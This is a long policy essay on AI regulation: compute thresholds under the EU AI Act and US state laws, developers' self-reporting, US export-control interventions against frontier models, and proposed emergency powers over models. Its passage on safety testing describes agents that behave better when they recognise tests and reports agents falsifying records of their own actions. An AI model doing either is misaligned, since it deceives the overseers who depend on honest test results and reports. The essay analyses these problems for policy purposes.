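Existing AI laws depend on a count of training compute to decide which models they cover, and on developers to report honestly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, while California, New York and Illinois apply their acts above 10^26. In each case the developer counts the operations, runs most of the tests and tells the authorities what it found. Even a rule that made developers report every escape from a test environment would depend on compute counts and honest reporting.

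### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate its training compute by any method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. In one method, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

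The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

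As a general rule, providers must include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters | Tests of the model, including adversarial tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is open to the public |
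| Earlier training of any weights that the developer builds on or merges | Training a parent model for distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model. A small model can acquire much of a larger one's ability this way while its own training-compute total stays low, because that total excludes the compute used to train the parent.

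### A model just below the EU threshold

Training compute depends on a model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, which in some large models are only a fraction of all their parameters. Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The developer does not yet have to notify the Commission, but the guidelines expect it to keep tracking total compute throughout the model's life.

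To improve the model at mathematics and programming, the developer then has it write ten answers to each problem in a large set and trains it on the best answer to each. Writing an answer takes only the first two operations per parameter, so the calculation for that step uses 2 instead of 6.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
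| Writing 5 trillion tokens of answers | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Training on the best tenth of them | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^23 | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The model now exceeds the EU compute threshold. The developer used more than three quarters of the added compute to generate answers, most of which it discarded.

The permitted margin of error is larger than the original gap. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Near the threshold, a model's legal class can therefore depend on how its developer estimated its compute.

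Under the guidelines, another company that trains the original model further normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, in this case 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large. If the company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the modified model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the company would not normally become its provider. The original developer's own model would still be below the threshold. The Commission could deal with such a case individually, because the one-third figure is only an indication that the model's generality, capabilities or risk have changed significantly.

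If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it must use a fixed figure instead. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, 90 times lower than the figure in the example. A developer can therefore change another company's legal position by keeping its compute secret.

Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification does, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A list of studies published by the European Commission (2025) includes a framework that uses how much a modified model's behaviour has changed to decide whether it counts as a new model.

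### Two opposite complaints about the threshold

One complaint is that the EU threshold is too low and covers models that are no longer exceptional. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

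A higher threshold would soon be out of date too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so adopting the American threshold would delay the problem for the EU by less than two years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called 10^26 FLOP an emerging standard, but predicted that it would rise over time so that it affected only a few systems.

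The opposite complaint is that dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Matching a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 would then take 10^25, the EU threshold, in 2026 and half that in 2027. The rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same result. Distillation can produce such a model sooner, because the compute used to train the model it learns from doesn't count toward the threshold.

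Specialised models can already be at the frontier of their field with much less compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a model for designing proteins that took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold.

Compute thresholds can also miss compute used after training. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute each time it runs, and often gives better answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this run-time compute has become more important relative to pre-training, as has reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. The EU's total counts reinforcement learning as training but leaves out the compute used for customers' tasks.

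The example model needs about 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it works as an agent and produces 50 million tokens over a long task, it uses about 10^19, or 100,000 times as many. Its legal class is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared imposes obligations based on run-time compute. It also cites several known techniques that could let a developer reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold.

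Outsiders often cannot tell which models are above a threshold. Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of parameters or training tokens, so lists of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP are partly estimates based on indirect evidence such as hardware and cost.

Experts also disagree about where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which ban training above a set amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP and the highest is 10^27. The example model, at 9 × 10^24, would be illegal under one of these proposals and below every training limit in the other three.

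No single figure can satisfy both groups of critics, because raising the EU threshold would help with the first complaint but worsen the second by leaving more efficient and specialised models below it.

### The reply that compute is only a first filter

Defenders of the AI Act can accept most of these criticisms, because the threshold only creates a presumption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports this limited use, concluding that a compute threshold works best as an easily applied first filter to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and data centre operators may be able to check it. But compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and models for different kinds of content need very different amounts.

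The EU can correct the compute threshold's errors in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. The guidelines also treat "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve, so this argument is more likely to succeed for a model that passes 10^25 FLOP years after the leaders did. California's act gives officials no comparable power to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

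The paper argues that the Commission could use its designation power to put ESM3 in the systemic-risk class, and Annex XIII supports this by listing biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider. However, only general-purpose models can be in that class. The guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion, and treat a model that can only model physical systems as too narrow. The Commission would have to decide that ESM3 was an exception, so a model that is dangerous in only one field might stay outside the class however capable it is.

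The defence also depends on the Commission doing the work, not all of which it treated as urgent in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating models down its list of priorities in an internal document. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, and notes that lower-priority items might still go ahead that year. By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and member states had asked for one. It had some reason to hesitate, since developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply.

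Researchers have proposed measures that depend less on compute. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre publishes, proposes combining a model's scores on several benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming into one measure of general capability. A statistical method called principal components analysis can do this because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The AI Office would choose a reference model, and any model that scored above it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

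*Frontier AI Auditing* would cover any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This test is closer to the Act's definition than a FLOP count, but it can't be applied before a model exists, and good general scores don't show whether a model can attack a network. The limit would move with the field without an amendment, though a company might not know it was covered until it had tested its model. A separate study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Reach matters for risks such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but a regulator can learn little from it about a model that only its developer uses.

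### What rests on the developer's word

Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Office learns about it mainly from its provider, which evaluates the model, sets the risk tiers and writes the model report. If something goes wrong, the provider is also the first to decide whether it was a serious incident.

A provider can get a misleading result without lying. A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Suppose a company must add expensive safeguards once its model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw without human help. If the model fails the test, the company saves money and can release the model sooner, so it has little reason to repeat the test with better tools.

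Outside evaluators have less reason to stop testing early, but they can only test what the company gives them. Through an ordinary interface, they can see the model's answers but not failed internal tests, other versions of the model or the discussions behind a decision to release it.

According to the guidelines, the market for outside evaluation is still developing, and evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. The Commission intends to take this into account in its enforcement, which is fair to providers but could leave weak tests unchallenged. However, it asked about such evaluations in its August requests for information.

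In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators across the industry. Constantin (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wants has been law in Europe since August 2025. This is partly right. The Code requires independent testing before release, but it is voluntary and lets a company skip that testing if it cannot find a suitable evaluator.

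### Tests that models recognise and reasoning that is hard to read

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it does elsewhere. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its developer will measure a rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.48%, about a quarter of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. Independent evaluation would not fix the problem by itself, because an outside evaluator using similar tests would also underestimate the rate.

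The July incident is indirect evidence on this point. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. A developer that relied on such records could unknowingly send the AI Office a false account. But these agents misbehaved during a test, so the incident does not show that models behave better when they recognise one.

A model's written reasoning can show that it has recognised a test. If it wrote that a task looked artificial and then chose the cautious option, the developer would know to distrust the result. This check is weaker if the reasoning is hard to follow or leaves out what determined the answer. Uuk relays the Commission's November questions about models that are harder to monitor, but those questions do not establish that this is happening. Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outside evaluators would need special access to find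 out.

### How authorities could check the claims

The Future Society and its partners want the EU to be able to check declared compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined, which include the EU and the United States, had an independent technical means of doing so. The main options for checking would reveal different things.

| Check | What it would reveal | Main cost or limit |
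|---|---|---|
| Comparing a declaration with data-centre records | Whether the declared compute is plausible | The records also include work that doesn't count |
| Monitoring built into chips | Large amounts of computation, including runs that nobody declared | New hardware or software, and intrusion into lawful work |
| Repeating some of the developer's tests | Whether the reported results hold up | Skilled testers and secure access to the model |
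| Placing outside evaluators inside the company | Failed tests, unreleased models and the reasons for decisions | Risk to trade secrets, and evaluators who may come to depend on the company |

The first check, which compares the declared compute with the data centre's records, takes the least effort. Suppose the developer of the example model declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and says that it used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their peak speed. Pre-training should then have taken about 26 days. If the records show 35 days, the total could have been 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. However, the developer might have spent the other nine days on failed experiments, which don't count towards the threshold. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for the training logs but could not conclude that the declaration was false.

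Finding an undeclared training run is harder, because the AI Office has no figure to compare with the records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines both problems. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites, which would undermine the first condition. Governments could monitor smaller sites too, but would then have to inspect many more businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

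Governments could also give developers a reason to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests supplying the newest AI chips only to companies that accept oversight. This would give governments some influence over developers abroad, but only while those developers had no other source of good chips.

Checking the leading companies' test results would probably improve safety more than checking their compute figures. Nobody disputes that their best models are above the EU threshold, so a more exact figure would not change their duties, but a flawed test could allow a dangerous model onto the market. The AI Office can already run its own evaluations, though it has few staff to do so. It could start by repeating a few important tests on each new model, without telling the developer in advance which ones. The audits that Illinois will require are no substitute,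 because the auditors do not have to test the models.

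## The case that discretionary interventions are replacing law

No US statute specifies when an official may approve or stop the release of a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless forced two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and OpenAI postponed the general release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Critics on the left and the right conclude that the White House now decides, without published rules, which new models people can use. If they are right, the thresholds and reporting requirements in state law have less influence on a release than the opinions of a few officials.

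### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first intervention of 2026 arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which bars contractors from using its products in their defence work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

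The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in northern California found the first designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). By mid-November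 Anthropic had challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

Neither designation stopped Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning still matters for safety because the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence against the company. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a power traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers could now be applied to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. A developer could therefore lose defence work over a refusal it built into its model as a safeguard.

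### From a refused request to an executive order

In the spring Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, the model it had withheld from general release. The White House reportedly told it not to, and Anthropic complied. It is unclear what the government could have done if the company had gone ahead.

Officials then drafted an executive order to make such contacts more regular. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe a leaked version that would have created a voluntary procedure. A developer could have asked the government whether its new model was a "covered frontier model", a category that the National Security Agency would define through classified tests. The developer could then have given officials and "trusted partners" access during a 90-day window before release, so that they could find and repair software flaws.

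The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing.

On 2 June the White House issued an order with the same title. Like the draft, it provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause prevents officials from basing a licensing system on that section, but it does not restrict the powers they already have under other laws, such as export control.

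### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same month. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos went to a smaller group. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent weeks trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

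On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed an individual licence to export either model or make it available to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to News Times (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

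Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive. The company had no reliable way to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The directive restricted only foreigners' access, which made it a poor substitute for a rule about dangerous models, and it worked as a safety measure partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality that evening, it could lawfully have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the jailbreak.

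On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not explain what that meant in terms another developer could apply.

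### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, but instead released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The delay lasted about 12 days. The Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

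OpenAI waited for approval that no law required, which is the best evidence for de facto licensing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes the review as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that threat mattered. The company could also have agreed because it shared the government's concern about hacking, or because it wanted good relations with a large customer. But its managers had seen Anthropic lose its two best models with 90 minutes' warning, and they knew what might happen if they refused.

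In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, what officials test or how long a review may take. China's filing system also makes developers wait, but its regulator uses a published test standard and lists the services it has accepted.

Since then the administration has moved towards commitments that apply to several companies at once. In late September Trump and AI executives agreed a voluntary accord on the responsibilities of frontier developers, though Trump called it "morally binding". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, which would take it to early February 2027.

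The task force's charter directs it to consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton went a little further on 17 October, saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). At its first meeting, the task force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). These plans could lead to published duties, but the task force can only recommend them.

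### What export control law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this through published regulations, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

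Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, as published by BIS, allows a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither ground fits the directive easily. The first concerns a list of countries, while Lutnick's ban covered every foreigner, including British hospital staff and Canadian programmers. The second has no such list, but on 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the act attaches to it. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions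 about his authority, evidence and criteria. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the full procedure, but that would justify a short ban better than a practice of imposing bans without ever consulting anyone.

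A harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco is treated as having exported it to Canada. But the rule covers the "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question to Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access amounts to release because a rival could ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing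 object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

The government's past statements also weaken its case. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control when it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

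Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more generous to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He argues that the weights are clearly a technology, so BIS could control who at Anthropic handles them. Some answers might also count, for example if they contained the information needed to build hacking tools already under export control. These arguments would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A ban on the weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, and a ban on dangerous answers would still allow most uses of Fable. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

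### How far a court could review it

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice of new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. But *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts export control from nearly all of the Act, including its sections on judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and licensing decisions under it were "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure. The regulation on "is informed" letters requires BIS to notify the company but not to set out its evidence.

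A company can still argue that Commerce has gone beyond what Congress allowed, but such a claim is hard to win. In 2022 Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic, considered a claim that the 2018 act did not allow export restrictions on foreign entities that violate human rights. The plaintiffs argued that the restriction violated "clear and mandatory" legal limits, but the court left it in place. A challenger to the June directive would have to meet a similar standard. The arguments about remote access are good, but a court could find the government's reading strained without finding that the directive violated a clear limit.

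Constitutional claims face a lower barrier because the exemption covers only the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic won in California partly because the judge found that the Pentagon had punished it for speaking publicly. To use the same argument against Commerce, the company would have needed evidence that Lutnick was punishing it for its speech rather than responding to the jailbreak.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). An order that lasts 18 days can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it. Without a ruling against the first letter, the government can still send another like it.

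### The critics' arguments

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government has published no criteria and offers no appeal. It writes of the withheld models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Cato also dislikes formal licensing, which it compares to the slow and sometimes political approval of new drugs. But a drug regulator must at least decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and let companies contest them. Cato considers the White House's approach "somehow worse" because it has the drawbacks of licensing without these protections.

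Cato also expects companies that avoid the voluntary tests to face retaliation. The Fable case does not support this very well, because Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the launch. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, writes that the government had reviewed and cleared the model, and that the ban came within 24 hours of another company's complaint. If that is correct, developers arguably face a worse risk than the one Cato describes, because a company can cooperate, pass the tests and still lose its model within a day.

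The Center for American Progress is more concerned about favouritism. It imagines an administration that secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but denies the Democrats the same status, or that delays one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also fears secret demands about what a model may say. There is no evidence that any of this has happened, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had to wait too. But secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect, and the California ruling shows that one department had already retaliated against an AI company. Two of Anthropic's fiercest public critics, Sacks and the Pentagon official Emil Michael, now have roles in the Super Intelligence Force.

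In Lawfare, Frazier and Rozenshtein complained of "the absence of any reliable process". They supported the abandoned May order and thought its opponents had misjudged the alternative. They argued that without even a voluntary procedure, officials would deal with each company through back channels until a serious threat appeared, and would then overreact. Lutnick sent his letter 17 days after the article was published. The June order had been issued by then, but there was still no framework for carrying it out.

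In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute in May 2026, Daniel Lyons rejects the shared premise that better rules are the answer. He argues that no official can certify a model as safe when its own developer cannot predict its behaviour. He would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits, and he cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as proof that self-restraint works, though that decision did not bind any other developer.

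### The government's case

Sacks has given the fullest public defence of the directive. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a "highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government showed that it could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, so they used export controls as a last resort.

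Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. It says the jailbreak was a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A security researcher cited by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed the findings and thought they showed ordinary defensive work. This supports Anthropic, but the government has not published its evidence, and the company has an interest in minimising the problem. Finding a flaw to repair it also takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so both descriptions could be partly true.

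The argument from speed is stronger. If a model available to hundreds of millions of people can help them attack hospitals or power stations, a procedure that takes months is useless. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power. As War on the Rocks puts it, an agency without proper legal authority is left "reaching for ill-fitting emergency tools". Congress is therefore partly responsible for the poor fit.

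Urgency can't explain everything the government did. It could excuse a letter without reasons on 12 June, but officials then had 18 days to give them. It does not explain why the first letter barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the safeguards. The exemption two weeks later shows that a narrower order was possible. No emergency in August required the framework to stay secret. Classified tests may have to remain classified, but the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can contest it.

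### Whether any law was replaced

"Replacing" implies that a law once governed these decisions and no longer does. That is true of very few of them.

| Intervention | Binding on the company? | Legal basis | Existing law or procedure affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to limit Mythos, spring | No | None stated | None |
| Supply-chain designations, March | Yes | Two procurement laws | One court found a breach of the law; another upheld the second designation |
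| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes | Export control law | No safety law; possibly the act's review and notice procedure |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June | No | None stated | None |
| Framework, August | No | Executive order of 2 June | None |
| Accord, September | No | None | None |

There was no federal law on frontier safety for the White House to displace. State laws stayed in force throughout, and California still required a developer that followed a White House request to publish its safety framework. In most of these cases the government filled a gap in the law, as critics concede when they demand that Congress create a process.

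The word "replacing" fits better in two respects. The administration has tried to displace state AI laws by executive action without offering a federal statute in their place, though the state frontier laws have survived so far. The June directive may also have bypassed a procedure Congress wrote. If BIS can always choose a private letter over a public rule, that procedure no longer has any practical effect, even though it remains law.

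The claim that the White House approves each new frontier model rests mainly on two episodes in one month, involving two companies. These episodes show that the government can delay a release and is willing to, but they are weak evidence of a settled system. However, a secret framework would produce little public evidence even if officials used it every week.

Discretion could still make a statute less likely, because a president who can already stop a model with a letter has little reason to ask Congress for a limited power to do so. So far, discretion seems to have had the opposite effect on Congress. The House members' questions came within a week of the directive, and several senators later asked to see the August framework. Members have introduced bills that would set out such a power, but none had become law by early December.

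### What the directive did to users in the EU

The gap argument does not work in the same way for Europe, where a law did apply. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 worldwide, so it had to meet the AI Act's obligations for providers from the day of release. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 11:21 p.m. Paris time, and European customers lost the model that night, although the AI Office had made no finding against it.

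The directive did not conflict with the AI Act, which sets conditions for selling a model in the EU but does not oblige anyone to keep selling it. Anthropic could comply with both by withdrawing Fable. But if the Commission restricted a model, it would have to justify the decision, and the Court of Justice could review it. Users in the EU lost Fable without either safeguard. A French company that objected would probably have had to sue in the United States, under a law that leaves judges little to review.

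The same was true when the models became available again. Lutnick lifted the controls once he was satisfied about American interests, which may differ from European ones. The AI Office could not yet demand to examine the new safeguards itself, because its enforcement powers began only in August. The AI Act can therefore keep a dangerous American model out of Europe, but it cannot guarantee Europeans access to a useful one.

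Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The article also points out a contradiction in American policy. A week before the directive, the administration had instructed its security agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system that US forces depend on. Yet the directive cut off allied governments that were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. When Lutnick relaxed the directive on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their European counterparts had to wait until he withdrew the controls four days later.

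## Whether emergency powers over models can be set out in statute

Two bills before the US Congress would give officials an explicit power to stop an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to rely on export control law when he forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The EU has had a comparable power since August, under Article 93 of the AI Act. Supporters of such laws want officials to meet stated criteria, give reasons and answer to a court. Sceptics doubt that legislators can describe in advance a danger nobody has seen.

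### The case for discretion

The sceptics' best evidence is that dangerous capabilities can emerge from training for other purposes. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, observe that Mythos gained advanced hacking ability when its developer trained it for software engineering. They expect models trained for biological research to become useful to people who want to make weapons. Legislators who list the dangers they know about may leave out the next one. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, counts only harm from a single incident, whereas an official with a general power could also act on harm spread across many. If criminals used a model for 2,000 separate thefts of $1 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the bill's $1 billion threshold.

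Officials may also have only hours to decide, and they may be unable to publish their reasons. For example, a notice that explained exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

A statute can deal with urgency and secrecy fairly easily. It can let an order take effect at once and require full reasons later, and let officials show sensitive evidence privately to the company or a congressional committee. The FRONTIER Act does all of this. Dangers the statute doesn't list are harder to cover, because a definition broad enough to include all of them would let officials use the power for almost anything, and a narrower one would miss some.

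### Where improvisation fails

Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that executive action will come before comprehensive legislation, but they object to improvising it. They consider Mythos a relatively easy case, because companies such as Mozilla could use private access to find and fix software flaws, perhaps within a few weeks. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer, so a government that started only after learning of a dangerous model would be too late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials may be unable to stop its spread.

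Developers may also share less with officials whose actions they cannot predict. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a developer that found dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to tell the government, leaving officials less time to prepare.

Much of this argument is about poor preparation, which a better emergency power would not fix. The two writers therefore recommend starting work before any emergency, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for new pathogens. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop evaluations of open-weight models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. But the point about developers staying silent favours a statute, because a company that knows what an order would require and how long it could last has less reason to hide a problem.

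### Three ways to write the power

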